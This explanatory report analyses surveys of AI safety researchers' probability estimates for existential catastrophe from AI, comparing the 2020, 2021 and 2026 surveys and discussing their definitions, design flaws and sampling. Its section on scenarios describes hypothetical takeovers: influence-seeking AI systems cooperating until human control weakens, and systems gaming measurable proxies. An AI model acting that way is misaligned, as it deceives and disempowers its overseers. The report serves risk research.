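Some respondents doubted that the comparison in Question 1 made sense. The respondent who answered 20% to both questions thought that a world that made a tremendous technical effort would also put far more effort into governance and ethics, and did not know how to allow for this. Another, who answered 25% and 30%, argued that a civilisation willing to pause everything for such a project must also be willing to accept less competitive AI systems. This respondent thought that willingness would remove most of the risk by itself, so the two answers should be close together.

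MichaelA doubted that the researchers would keep to technical work. He thought that, given 200 years, they would end up doing a lot of moral philosophy, political science and AI governance, and would find ways to make it look technical if someone forbade it. He expected them to notice early on that the largest remaining problems were not technical, and thought it would be crazy to carry on as if they were.

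Bensinger's note partly answers the first objection. It stipulates that the emulation technology changes nothing else, so respondents did not have to imagine a wiser or more patient civilisation. But it does not specify what the researchers may work on, so MichaelA's objection stands. The wider the range of topics they work on, the more catastrophes they prevent and the higher the answer to Question 1 should be. One respondent, who answered 60% and 80%, said that the 60% might rise if "technical" research included philosophy and social science. Another, at MIRI, did not use the stipulated comparison. This person answered 50% to Question 1, picturing alignment research going "much better" without an ideal effort by the whole of civilisation.

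### How large a loss is drastic?

The phrase "drastically less than it could have been" had already confused one respondent, and readers later argued about it at greater length. One asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether the loss was relative or absolute. If the future could be astronomically valuable, losing a thousandth of that value would be an enormous absolute loss, even though 99.9% would remain.

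Bensinger replied that he meant a large relative loss. He had written "overall value" for that reason, had borrowed some of his language from Bostrom's definition, and had put "existential risk" in the survey's title, which every respondent could see. He said that humanity loses hundreds of thousands of stars for every day it delays colonising space, so almost any tiny mistake would qualify if the question meant an absolute loss. No respondent had reported confusing relative and absolute losses, though he granted that someone could misread the question without noticing.

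Bensinger's own threshold, a loss of 10% of the future's value, was also unusually low. Another reader objected that most people would set it much higher, perhaps at 90%, and quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who held that any existential catastrophe destroys most of humanity's potential. Bensinger found it odd to exclude a loss of 40%. In his experience, distinguishing a loss of 40% from one of 0.4% was more often useful than distinguishing 90% from 40%. After looking again at Bostrom's categories, he conceded that Bostrom's view was closer to Ord's, since a "flawed realization" achieves only a small fraction of the possible value. He was glad that he had not put his own definition in the survey.

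He had left the threshold vague on purpose, reasoning that if failures with AGI almost always destroy 98% or more of the future's value, arguing over whether the line is at 50% or 80% is a waste of time. This defence is reasonable for respondents who expected such extreme failures, but not for those who had in mind partial losses, such as a future in which arbitrary preferences are satisfied. A reader suggested asking about several thresholds, such as 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99%, to see whether the answers would differ.

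Even a number would not have made the two questions fully comparable. Question 1 asks respondents to compare the future with that of a world that made the huge research effort, so a future that achieves 40% of its potential does not count if that world would have achieved only 45%. The survey did not say what to compare the future with in Question 2. The respondent who answered 60% and 80% asked whether to imagine AI that somehow did what its deployers wanted, or a world that made a serious effort to solve alignment, and chose the first.

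### What the answers imply about the value of technical research

The share of misalignment catastrophes that technical research would prevent is useful to anyone deciding whether to fund it. In the notation above, the share for the huge effort is P(A and B) divided by P(B), and it can be no higher than P(A) divided by P(B). For the respondent who answered 20% and 90%, the share is between 11% and 22%. For another, at MIRI, who answered 96% and 98%, it is between 96% and 98%. Both thought misalignment would very probably ruin the future, but they disagreed sharply about how likely technical research was to prevent it.

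Most answers are less informative, because only 12 of the 43 respondents gave two answers that add up to more than 100%. For everyone else, the share could be zero. For example, the three people who answered 10% to both questions could consistently believe either that the huge effort would prevent every misalignment catastrophe or that it would prevent none.

A low answer to Question 1 is also ambiguous. Three respondents answered 5%, and their answers to Question 2 were 6%, 10% and 30%. The one who answered 30% must have thought that even the huge effort would prevent at most a sixth of misalignment catastrophes. The one who answered 6% saw little danger of misalignment, perhaps because they thought the problem was easy or that researchers would solve it in time. If researchers do solve it in time, their work is extremely valuable, and the answer is low only because people will do enough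 of it. Question 1 measures the harm from a shortfall in research, not the value of the research that people actually do.

The answers also don't measure how much a little more research would help. Ten thousand people working for 200 years is two million researcher-years, and a forty-year career is one part in 50,000 of that. A respondent who answered 20% might think that the first few thousand researcher-years would bring most of the benefit, or that the first million would bring none. A funder would need to know which, and what else has to go right. The respondent who answered 20% and 90% called technical research necessary, and would presumably object to citing the 20% as a reason to do less of it.

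## What did the 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers find?

Nine months before Bensinger's survey, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked a wider group of researchers to estimate the probability of existential catastrophe from AI, whether or not better technical work would have prevented it. The median estimate was 10%. The organisers mainly wanted to know which kinds of catastrophe researchers expected, and respondents disagreed widely about this.

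### Who took part

Clarke and colleagues contacted 135 people. Some worked at a dozen organisations, including Mila, a machine learning institute in Montreal, and the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and nonprofits. The others were independent researchers those organisations had recommended. Seventy-five people responded.

The organisers wanted only people who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk from AI. Others would mostly have repeated what their colleagues believed, so the survey would in effect have counted the same opinion several times.

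None of the three organisers had experience with surveys. They tested the questions in about ten calls, in which a tester filled in the survey while thinking aloud. Clarke later wrote that testers were good at spotting flaws but bad at fixing them. Respondents picked each probability from a list instead of typing a number, because the organisers thought people reason poorly about very small probabilities. The list had far more options below 10% than above 90%, which may have lowered the answers.

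### What counted as a catastrophe due to AI

The organisers used Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. They called one "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, and they named three kinds. AI might cause the catastrophe directly. It might be an essential contributor, for example if new AI weapons lead to a war that would not otherwise have happened. Humanity might also survive but use AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. The definition covers misuse and war as well as misalignment.

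A reader on LessWrong pointed out that the survey's definition of an AI existential catastrophe also covers catastrophes that AI did not cause but could have prevented. Suppose nobody has built AGI by 2050, and a nuclear war that year causes an existential catastrophe. If an aligned AGI would have prevented the war, the case counts, because humanity could have avoided the catastrophe by developing AI differently. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have said so clearly in the instructions. Daniel Filan, who had taken the survey, remembered being unsure whether to count them. Schuett, replying for Clarke and colleagues, called the criticism justified. He guessed that most respondents had not thought of such cases, but granted that Filan's experience was some evidence to the contrary.

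Another reader objected that the definition combines the risk of too much AI with the risk of too little. The reader argued that a combined total can't guide action, because reducing the first risk might mean shutting down AI research and reducing the second might mean funding more of it. The organisers answered that different decisions about AI would have saved humanity in both cases, and that they only wanted to learn what researchers thought would go wrong, not what anyone should do about it.

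That answer works fairly well for the questions about particular scenarios, most of which have a definite cause. It works less well for the overall estimate, which most people will read as the danger from building advanced AI. Respondents who counted catastrophes from too little AI will have given a higher figure than they otherwise would. Clarke suspected that others may have made the opposite error by taking "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, despite the definition, and so leaving out catastrophes that humanity survives. Nobody knows which mistake was more common.

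### The overall estimates

The write-up of June 2021 does not contain the overall estimates. Clarke had posted them shortly before, in a comment under Bensinger's results.

| Existential catastrophe due to AI | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At any time | 23% | 10% |
| Within the next 50 years | 12% | 5% |
| If longtermist work on AI safety and governance stopped | 32% | 25% |

Bensinger's respondents gave higher figures, although his questions were narrower. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, individual estimates in the 2020 survey ranged from 0.1% to 100%. An answer of 100% seems less absurd under such a broad definition than it would if the question covered only machines killing everyone, because a person could be certain that humanity will make some permanent and very harmful mistake with AI without knowing which.

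Each person's estimate for any time includes the next 50 years, so if the same people answered both questions, the difference between the two means is the average probability they gave to a catastrophe after 2070. That difference is 11 of the 23 percentage points, so in August 2020 respondents placed nearly half of the risk more than 50 years away. Many have presumably revised their estimates since.

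For the third estimate, respondents imagined that AI safety and governance received no further money or work from people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality, which are overlapping sets of ideas. Longtermism gives great moral weight to the far future, effective altruism tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and rationality here means the ideas of the community around LessWrong. Nothing else important about the world would change, so companies, governments and other academics would continue any safety work they did for their own reasons.

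The mean was 9 points higher in that world. On average, respondents therefore expected the future work of these communities to lower the probability of catastrophe from 32% to 23%, a reduction of a little over a quarter. (The medians differ by 15 points, but medians can't be subtracted in this way.) That is an enormous benefit to expect from one loose movement, and if it is even roughly right, the work is worth far more than it costs. But many respondents did this work for a living, so they were probably already inclined to think it useful. They also expected nearly three quarters of the risk to remain despite the work.

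### The five scenarios

In the main part of the survey, respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and gave the probability that it had happened in each of five ways, or in some other way. The organisers chose these five because they were the most prominent in earlier discussions.

The first scenario, "Superintelligence", is named after Bostrom's 2014 book. In this scenario, a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and the future contains very little of what people value. One reason it might happen quickly is that a system slightly better than humans at AI research could speed up the development of its successors.

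Two more scenarios came from an essay by the researcher Paul Christiano, "What failure looks like". In Part 2, developers train many AI systems and keep those that appear to perform well. A system that seeks influence for its own purposes will also perform well, because doing so keeps it in operation and gives it control of important resources. Such systems may cooperate for years, until some disruption weakens human control and many of them stop cooperating at once. Humans then die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.

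Part 1 describes a more gradual failure, in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives the example of a robot police officer that must reduce the crime rate and does so by making crimes hard to report. As such systems take over more of the economy and government, the measurements keep improving while people permanently lose some of their influence over what happens.

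In the other two scenarios, humans cause the catastrophe deliberately. One is a war that would not have been catastrophic without developments in AI. A country with a military lead in AI might attack before its rivals catch up, or its rivals might attack first because they expect this. The other is misuse of AI outside such a war. For example, terrorists might use AI to invent a superweapon, or a dictatorship might use AI to crush dissent forever.

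The medians for all five scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%, and the means were between 15% and 18%. The "other" option had a median of 20% and a mean of 25%. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind. Most of these had no public write-up, and a few were variations on the first three.

Medians for different scenarios can't simply be added, and these six sum to only 70% to 82.5%. Clarke and colleagues instead added up each respondent's own figures for the three scenarios of misaligned AI, then took the median of those totals, which was 50%. The field mainly discussed misaligned AI systems that take control, but the typical respondent gave them only about half of the probability, or somewhat more if the variations listed under "other" are included.

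### From a conditional to an unconditional probability

To find out how likely a respondent thinks a scenario is in the real world, one has to multiply the conditional probability by that person's overall estimate. Imagine a respondent who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI at 10%:

| Scenario | Probability, given a catastrophe | Unconditional probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
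| Superintelligence | 10% | 1% |
| What failure looks like, Part 2 | 20% | 2% |
| What failure looks like, Part 1 | 20% | 2% |
| War | 10% | 1% |
| Misuse | 15% | 1.5% |
| Other | 25% | 2.5% |
| Total | 100% | 10% |

This person gives the three misaligned AI scenarios a combined 50%, but thinks there is only a 5% chance that any of them will happen. Someone who thought a catastrophe was 60% likely could fill in the middle column the same way, but would put that chance at 30%.

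The product of the survey's two medians, 10% and 50%, is also 5%, but the median respondent's figure could be different, and the organisers did not publish it.

*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* makes a related mistake in concluding that people in the field mostly put the probability of human extinction from unaligned AI at about 10%. The 10% is the median estimate for any existential catastrophe due to AI, including those caused by war or misuse and those that humanity survives. Respondents who understood the definition must have thought extinction from unaligned AI less likely than existential catastrophe due to AI overall, unless they gave every other kind zero probability.

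### How much the respondents disagreed

Although the medians were similar, most respondents considered some scenarios clearly more likely than others, and they disagreed about which ones. Of the respondents, 96% gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, 89% to at least two, and 64% to at least three. These percentages are weak evidence of this by themselves, because the average share of six options is about 17%, and a person with mild preferences could easily put one or two of them below 10%. But if everyone had dismissed the same scenarios, those scenarios would have had much lower medians than the rest, and none did.

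For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, far above the typical answer.

The organisers measured the spread with the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between an answer and the mean. It ranged from 9 to 18 percentage points across the scenarios and was 13 points for Superintelligence. Complete agreement would give zero. For comparison, the organisers imagined complete polarisation, with respondents split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option. That would give about 28 points, so the real respondents were between a third and two thirds of the way from complete agreement to complete polarisation.

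The interquartile ranges were between 15 and 31 percentage points wide. For Superintelligence, the field's best-known scenario, the range was 5% to 20%, meaning that about a quarter of respondents gave it a probability of 5% or less and about a quarter gave it 20% or more.

Professional background explains a little of this. People in government and policy work gave somewhat higher probabilities to war and misuse, while technical people worried more about AI systems that optimise for the wrong thing. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* estimates the difference as roughly 10% versus 15%, based on hard-to-read graphs. Bensinger asked whether people who favoured one scenario also tended to favour another, which would suggest that the field had a few rival schools. Clarke found only weak correlations, but said they might have been stronger if the organisers had not told respondents to skip any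 scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

Respondents also had little confidence in their own answers. They rated their certainty on a scale from 0 (answers selected at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die), and the median rating was 2.

Clarke and colleagues concluded that researchers should study the neglected scenarios in more detail and look for new ones. They admitted that so much disagreement, after several attempts to clarify the issues, might instead mean that this is very hard to do. They thought this less likely because few people had tried. Nearly all the alternatives to Superintelligence had become prominent only in the previous four years or so.

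### Changing views of the Superintelligence scenario

The organisers also asked how respondents' views had changed since their first year in the field, and 69% reported that they had lowered their probability for the Superintelligence scenario, in which a single system rapidly outgrows human control. Clarke and colleagues warned against concluding that researchers had rejected this idea, because respondents might find it as plausible as before but think it more likely than they once did that some other catastrophe will happen first.

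The explanation may also be simpler. People who joined the field when *Superintelligence* was almost the only detailed account of an AI catastrophe had few other scenarios to assign probability to, and would have shifted some of it as new accounts appeared. The figure also depends on people's memories of what they believed years earlier, since nobody had recorded their estimates at the time.

The organisers later regretted the scenario's name, because Bostrom's book describes many other scenarios and they had picked the one they thought most readers remember.

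### Overlapping scenarios

Several respondents complained that the scenarios were not mutually exclusive. The organisers had tried to separate some of them. Part 1 excluded cases in which Superintelligence or Part 2 also occurred, and misuse excluded wars that would not have happened without AI. But if terrorists deliberately built an AI system hostile to humanity and it took over the world, that would be both misuse and the Superintelligence scenario. Two respondents who expected this outcome could have given opposite answers, so some of the measured disagreement may have been about how to classify outcomes rather than what would happen. The organisers had anticipated the problem. During testing, they made a change to the scenarios that one tester wanted, and the next tester asked them to reverse it.

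The overlap between scenarios matters most to anyone using the figures to set priorities. In 2023 a reader, Maxime Riché, matched each scenario with the kind of work that would make it less likely. He calculated that improving cooperation was half as important as solving the hard version of the alignment problem, a much smaller gap than he saw in the field's priorities. Clarke doubted that the survey could support this conclusion, because the respondents had been very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and no kind of work corresponds to a single scenario. Better cooperation, for example, might prevent both a war and the careless deployment of a misaligned system.

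Riché replied that uncertainty is a poor reason to discard the results unless something more reliable is available, and that the three scenarios of misaligned AI did not seem to overlap much with war and misuse. He was probably right about the first point. But Clarke's last objection is hard to answer, because a scenario's probability shows how much risk there is to prevent, not how much of it any one kind of work would prevent. Riché agreed that his model needed to be more precise about this.

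Clarke later thought that the survey had asked for too many exact numbers about vague ideas. People who understand "existential catastrophe" or "misuse" differently are in effect answering different questions, and the organisers may never notice. For example, the organisers wanted to know whether "general" or "specific" arguments had led people to work on AI risk, but some respondents rejected or misunderstood the distinction, so they could not draw a clear conclusion. Several readers found the answers to the two free-form questions the most interesting part. Clarke regretted not including more questions of this kind, and thought that interviews might have worked better for such a small field.

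He also regretted that the organisers had not committed to a method of analysis before they saw the data. They had hoped that interesting patterns would emerge, and reviewers found flaws in their first conclusions. Anyone who searches a large set of answers for patterns will find some by chance, so there is reason for caution about secondary findings, such as the differences between policy and technical people. This problem hardly affects the medians and means, which only describe the 75 respondents' answers.

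### The unpublished paper

The June 2021 write-up is an abbreviated version. Clarke and colleagues offered a longer one to people who explained why they wanted it, and wrote that they might publish it later. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which appeared that summer, described the full paper as not currently public.

It does not seem to have come out since. GovAI, the AI governance research organisation that employed Carlier, included only the forum post from this survey in its list of work from 2021. It put the post under essays and other public work, and its survey research section contains two different papers. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) also relies on the forum post. It describes the survey's aim as finding the most likely scenarios, "not to estimate the probability of risks", and gives no overall estimate.

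The raw answers are not public either, because the organisers promised respondents that nobody else would see them. Readers have only the summary figures the organisers chose to report. Unlike with Bensinger's survey, they cannot check, for example, whether the respondents who thought a catastrophe most likely were also the most worried about misaligned AI.

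## Why did two surveys nine months apart give different numbers?

The 2020 survey covered any existential catastrophe due to AI, including one caused by war or misuse. Its median estimate was 10% and its mean was 23%. Nine months later, Bensinger's Question 2, which was narrower, had a median of 30% and a mean of 40%. The broader event should have had the higher estimates, as Clarke pointed out when he posted his results under Bensinger's. Clarke and Bensinger then suggested most of the possible explanations.

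The gap would be wider if both figures covered the same event. The median respondent in 2020 assigned half of the conditional probability to the three scenarios of misaligned AI. If those scenarios also made up half of the 23% mean, the 2020 figure comparable to Question 2 would be about 12%. Their share of the mean could be larger, because respondents with high overall estimates may have attributed more than half of the risk to misaligned AI.

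Neither Clarke nor Bensinger proposed that researchers had changed their minds between the surveys, though this is possible. To account for the difference, the typical researcher would have had to triple their estimate in nine months.

### MIRI's share of the respondents

Clarke pointed out that people from MIRI were much more common in Bensinger's sample. They made up five of the 27 respondents who named an affiliation in 2021 (19%), but one of 43 in 2020 (2%). The five had a mean of 80% on Question 2. Another 16 people who gave single figures named no affiliation, and 22 named some other organisation, so the overall mean is

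(5 × 80% + 16 × 44.6% + 22 × 27.8%) ÷ 43 ≈ 40%.

Leaving out some of these groups gives the following results:

| Answers included | People | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021, Question 2, everyone | 43 | 40% | 30% |
| 2021, without those who named MIRI | 38 | 35% | 30% |
| 2021, only those who named another organisation | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| 2020, existential catastrophe due to AI | 75 | 23% | 10% |

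Removing the MIRI respondents narrows the 17-point gap between the two means by 5 points, and counting only the 22 narrows it by 12. Keeping everyone who named an affiliation, but weighting MIRI at its 2020 share of one in 43, lowers that group's mean from 37% to 29%.

Whether 35% or 28% is the fairer figure depends on how many of the 16 people who named no affiliation worked at MIRI. If none did, there is no good reason to leave them out, and 35% is fairer. If five did and answered like their colleagues, the other eleven would have a mean of about 29%, almost the same as the 22. That would also mean that ten of the 17 people at MIRI who received the survey responded, compared with about a third of everyone else. This is possible, but the published answers are not enough to confirm it. The 2020 survey has the same problem, since 32 of its 75 respondents named no affiliation and some of them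 may also have worked at MIRI.

The medians barely change, because removing the five highest of 43 answers moves the middle by only two or three places. Even the 22 had a median of 26%. MIRI's larger share therefore explains between about 30% and 70% of the gap in means, but at most a fifth of the gap in medians. The 28% and 23% figures aren't directly comparable, despite looking close, because the 2020 figure also includes war and misuse.

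### Who else received the surveys

Bensinger was surprised that the answers from outside MIRI were still so high. He would have expected MIRI to matter less than the other differences between the two groups of recipients. Both surveys went to MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy. Bensinger also sent his to DeepMind, OpenAI and people who had recently left OpenAI, while Clarke and colleagues also sent theirs to eight other organisations and some independent researchers. Bensinger's recipients therefore included more AI researchers, and Clarke's included more people at small groups and at places where advanced AI was not the main concern.

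The six people who named OpenAI had a mean of 21% on Question 2, so excluding them would raise the overall mean from 40% to 43% and widen the gap between the surveys. The mean was about 30% among the 16 who named FHI, CHAI or Open Philanthropy, all of which Clarke had also contacted. If people at those three places held the same views in 2020, Clarke's other respondents must have given considerably lower answers. If the three places supplied half of his sample, the other half must have had a mean of about 16%.

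A difference in who responded is a plausible explanation, because Clarke contacted more governance organisations, and strategy researchers gave lower answers than technical ones in the 2021 survey. But the strategy researchers' median on Question 2 was still about 17%. Even if everyone in the 2020 survey had been like them, the median would probably have been above 10%, though a sample of ten people is too small to be sure.

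The organisers also wanted different people to respond. Clarke wanted people with their own views on existential risk from AI, while Bensinger wanted anyone who did long-term research on AI. Bensinger guessed that his respondents included more alignment researchers who had thought little about forecasting the risk. He thought Clarke's might include more people who had spent a day on a careful estimate but worked mainly on biosecurity or another subject.

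It isn't obvious why this would lower Clarke's figures. In *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, Clarke warned against requiring too much expertise, because people who have thought longest about a scenario probably take it more seriously. By that reasoning, his own requirement should have raised the answers.

A respondent to the 2020 survey suggested that it went to a wider group, with more people who defer to what they think the experts believe. If experts are reluctant to publish high estimates, such people will underestimate the consensus. But Clarke had tried to exclude them, so this could explain the gap only if many responded anyway.

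### Choosing from a list

Bensinger let respondents enter any probability, whereas Clarke's respondents chose the closest of 33 options, starting with 0.0001%. Fourteen options were below 10%, but only two, 95% and 100%, were above 90%. Bensinger argued that respondents would take so many low options as a sign that low answers are normal. The low options also came first, and he had to scroll down three pages on his screen to see 65% or 80%, though he doubted that the order was a big factor.

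Rounding can't explain the difference. Moving each of Bensinger's 43 answers to the nearest option on Clarke's list leaves the median for Question 2 at 30%. The list could have lowered the results only by influencing what people believed or were willing to report.

Survey researchers have found that answer options can influence how people respond. Schwarz et al. (1991) explain that respondents assume the options reflect what the researcher knows or expects, and take the middle of the range to be average and the ends to be extreme. This work studied how people report behaviour, but a person who can't decide between 10% and 40% might look for the same sort of hint.

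The middle option on Clarke's list was 20%, with sixteen options on either side. A respondent who wanted to seem average would lower an answer of 40% and raise an answer of 5%. This could lower a median of 30% towards 20%, but not below it. If the list produced a median of 10%, the order of the options or the large number of low ones must also have lowered the answers.

Research on health risks offers a closer parallel. Some surveys have used a scale that enlarges the range from 0% to 1% so that people can report very small risks. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) report in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* that critics objected that such a scale biases answers towards low probabilities. Clarke's list similarly has five options below 1%. Online surveys can avoid the problem by showing everyone an ordinary scale first and enlarging the bottom only for people who answer between 0% and 1%.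 That would have addressed Clarke's concern about very small probabilities without showing five of them to every respondent.

Letting people type any probability can also distort the results. Bruine de Bruin and Carman randomly assigned 5,366 people in the Netherlands to type their probabilities of various health events or mark them on one of two visual scales. Those who typed gave more answers of exactly 0%, 50% and 100%. Some people write 50% because they have no idea, and a few such answers could have raised Bensinger's results. Any effect was probably small, because the difference between typing and using a scale was largest among people who were bad with numbers, and at least four of the people who answered 50% to Question 2 also wrote substantive comments.

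Format had a much larger effect when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of unlikely events, such as dying from lightning, and then filled in a "1-in-X" chance. The median was one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. People who think about AI risk for a living have firmer opinions, and Clarke's list used percentages, so the list's effect must have been far smaller, but a factor of three would be enough to get from 30% to 10%.

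Of the 38 people in the 2021 survey who did not name MIRI, nine answered 10% or less to Question 2. The median would have fallen to 10% if about ten more, roughly one in four of the 38, had done the same. A list might have had that much influence, since many of them called their numbers unstable, but nobody has measured the effect on safety researchers.

### Wording and length

Clarke thought the wording might have contributed too. "Drastically less than it could have been" and "existential catastrophe" were supposed to mean roughly the same thing, but the first sounded more likely to him. A respondent might count a pleasant but disappointing future as the first but not think of it when asked about a catastrophe. If some of Clarke's respondents took "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, as he suspected, that would have widened the gap further.

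Both effects would shift the results in the direction observed, but it is hard to say how far. Clarke said the difference in definitions would not have changed his own estimate. Both surveys drew on Bostrom's definition, so anyone who read carefully would have had much the same idea in mind. The wording probably mattered most to people who read quickly, and Clarke noted that respondents often skip clarifications.

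Bensinger also mentioned that his survey was much shorter, so it might have attracted people who were busier, lazier or less interested in the topic. I would give this explanation little weight, because people with little interest in AI risk seem, if anything, likely to give lower estimates, and the shorter survey had the lower response rate.

### The organiser's known views

Bensinger worked at MIRI and was known to think the risk was high. In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* he warned that this might have influenced people's answers, and that those who had followed his argument with Carlsmith might have been pulled toward the numbers they had seen there. Clarke agreed that this was probably part of the explanation. Bensinger removed respondents' names before releasing the data, so at least some people answered knowing he could see who they were.

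He checked whether his employer, MIRI, had affected who responded. People at MIRI made up about 15% of the recipients and 19% of the respondents who named an affiliation, a difference of roughly one person. This comparison doesn't show whether people elsewhere changed their answers to suit him. If they did, still no one who named OpenAI gave an answer above 30%.

Anchoring is a less convincing explanation because the probabilities of catastrophe in that argument, 5% and 10%, were low. Remembering either figure would, if anything, have lowered a respondent's answer. Bensinger's general pessimism could still have influenced respondents, but that is closer to social pressure than to anchoring on a number.

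Social pressure may also have lowered the 2020 answers. One person who took that survey remembered feeling uneasy about giving 65% to things he expected many respected people in effective altruism to put at 10%. He gave his real estimates anyway, but others who felt the same unease may have lowered theirs.

Some researchers have raised a similar suspicion about the AI Impacts surveys of machine learning researchers. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, they suggested that the effective altruism movement, which has helped to fund AI Impacts, may have influenced the framing of the questions. This criticism is about how organisers write questions, and it isn't evidence that respondents give different answers to different organisers.

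MichaelA, who had been puzzled by the high 2021 results, suspected that something about Bensinger's survey had attracted pessimists or encouraged high answers. But he would not have expected Bensinger's identity to have such a large effect, and thought several small effects might have combined.

### Chance

Clarke included random noise in his explanation, and samples this small will inevitably differ somewhat. The mean answer of the 22 people who named an organisation other than MIRI has a standard error (its typical error from chance alone) of about 4 percentage points, so the 5-point difference between it and the 2020 mean could easily be due to chance.

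The difference in medians is much harder to explain this way. A median of 10% means that at least 38 of the 75 people in the 2020 survey answered 10% or less, assuming they all answered the question. Only nine of 43 did so on Question 2. If both groups had been random samples from one population, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time. Without the five people from MIRI, the figure is about 1%.

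These calculations somewhat understate how easily chance could have produced the difference. Neither group was a random sample, and colleagues who discuss AI risk every day influence each other's opinions, so 43 answers from them carry less information than 43 independent answers would. The result could change noticeably depending on whether a few like-minded people at one office responded.

### How to test the explanations

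The raw answers from 2020 would help most with the question of who responded. Clarke and his co-organisers could use them to calculate the median for the four organisations that both surveys covered, and to separate technical from governance researchers. They would have to do this themselves because they had promised confidentiality. Clarke later found that promise frustrating because it also prevented them from bringing in others to help with the analysis.

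An even better test would compare the answers of people who took both surveys. There were probably some, given the overlap between organisations. If the same people typically answered around 10% in 2020 and 30% in 2021, differences between the samples could not be the main explanation. It would still be unclear whether the list, the wording or the organiser caused the change, or whether these people had changed their minds.

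Separating those explanations would require an experiment. Half of the respondents could choose from Clarke's list while the other half typed a number, with everything else the same. The same method would work for comparing the two wordings, or invitations from two organisers with different reputations.

The main obstacle is that the field is small. Suppose the list alone raised the share of people answering 10% or less from 21% to 50%, enough to explain the whole gap in medians. An experiment with about 40 people in each half would then have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the list raised the share only from 35% to 50%, each half would need about 170 people for the same chance, and Clarke contacted only 135 in total. Researchers could use fewer people by giving each person both formats a few months apart, though some would remember and repeat their first answer.

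## What have surveys of the safety community found since 2023?

The latest survey of the safety community seems to be the one that the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security sent to attendees in February 2026. They asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and the median answer was 25%. Two earlier surveys are hard to compare with it because the 2023 survey reached only one company's staff, and the 2024 survey measured agreement with statements about AI safety instead of asking for a probability of catastrophe.

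### The Summit survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that runs conferences for the effective altruism movement, holds the Summit for people who lead work on existential risk. Fifty-nine of them let the organisers publish their answers. The mean was 34.1%, the interquartile range was 14% to 50%, and the answers ran from 5% to 95%. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%. Nine people answered 70% or more, which raised the mean considerably, since the other 50 averaged at most about 28%.

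The organisers did not publish how many people they invited, how many came or how many filled in the survey, so the response rate is unknown. They acknowledged that surveying only attendees biases the results, and that leaving out everyone who withheld consent adds a second bias. Labenz and Thomson (2023) expected about 160 attendees when they announced the 2023 edition in *Summit on Existential Security 2023*. The size of the 2026 edition is not public, but if it was as large, the 59 were a little over a third of those present.

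Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote most of the organisers' report. The organisers say they checked all the claims by hand and found no errors. The percentages match the counts (43 of 59 is 73%, for example), but outsiders cannot recalculate the median or the mean because the individual answers are not public.

### What respondents meant by disempowerment

The question did not mention AI, so a nuclear war or a pandemic that killed everyone would also count. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause and attributed most of their probability to the indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Most of the other published comments on this question were about AI or losing control, so AI probably accounts for most of the 25%, but the survey doesn't show how much.

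In their comments, respondents also understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One did not count a future in which "reflected human preferences maintain a major influence", even if humans as they are today no longer existed. Another counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived, which excluded a deliberate handover to AI successors that shared many of those values. A third counted loss of control alone. This person put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that such a future might not be bad. A fourth found the term hard to define and asked how far most people control their own time even today, which suggests they were thinking of individuals rather than humanity as a whole.

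These readings give different answers about the same futures:

| Permanent outcome | Humanity must lose control | Humanity must lose control and its values | Most individuals must lose control of their lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems rule and preserve what people value | Counts | Does not count | Depends on how they rule |
| AI systems rule and pursue something worthless | Counts | Counts | Counts |
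| A dictator and his successors rule with obedient AI | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |

The organisers could have avoided some of this ambiguity by asking about extinction and disempowerment separately, because the two probabilities can be very different. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, commented under the results that he put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated that a takeover would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 9% chance of extinction, though some of that may fall after 2100 because Greenblatt allowed up to 300 years for extinction to follow.

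The Summit's 25% is therefore not an estimate of the probability that AI will kill everyone.

### Timelines and risk

The organisers also asked when respondents thought there would be a 50% chance of AGI. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, whether or not anyone had adopted it. The median answer was 2033, with an interquartile range of 2031 to 2036. Some respondents would have given earlier dates if the definition had covered only work done on a computer, because they expected robots to take longer.

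A person who expects AGI in the early 2030s will probably also expect most of the danger to come well before 2100, so removing the 2100 deadline would not change their answer much. The deadline would have mattered more in 2020, when respondents placed nearly half of the risk from AI more than 50 years away.

Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.25, negative because an earlier year is a smaller number). Differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. The correlation is also uncertain because there were only 59 respondents. If they had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about −0.48 to just above zero.

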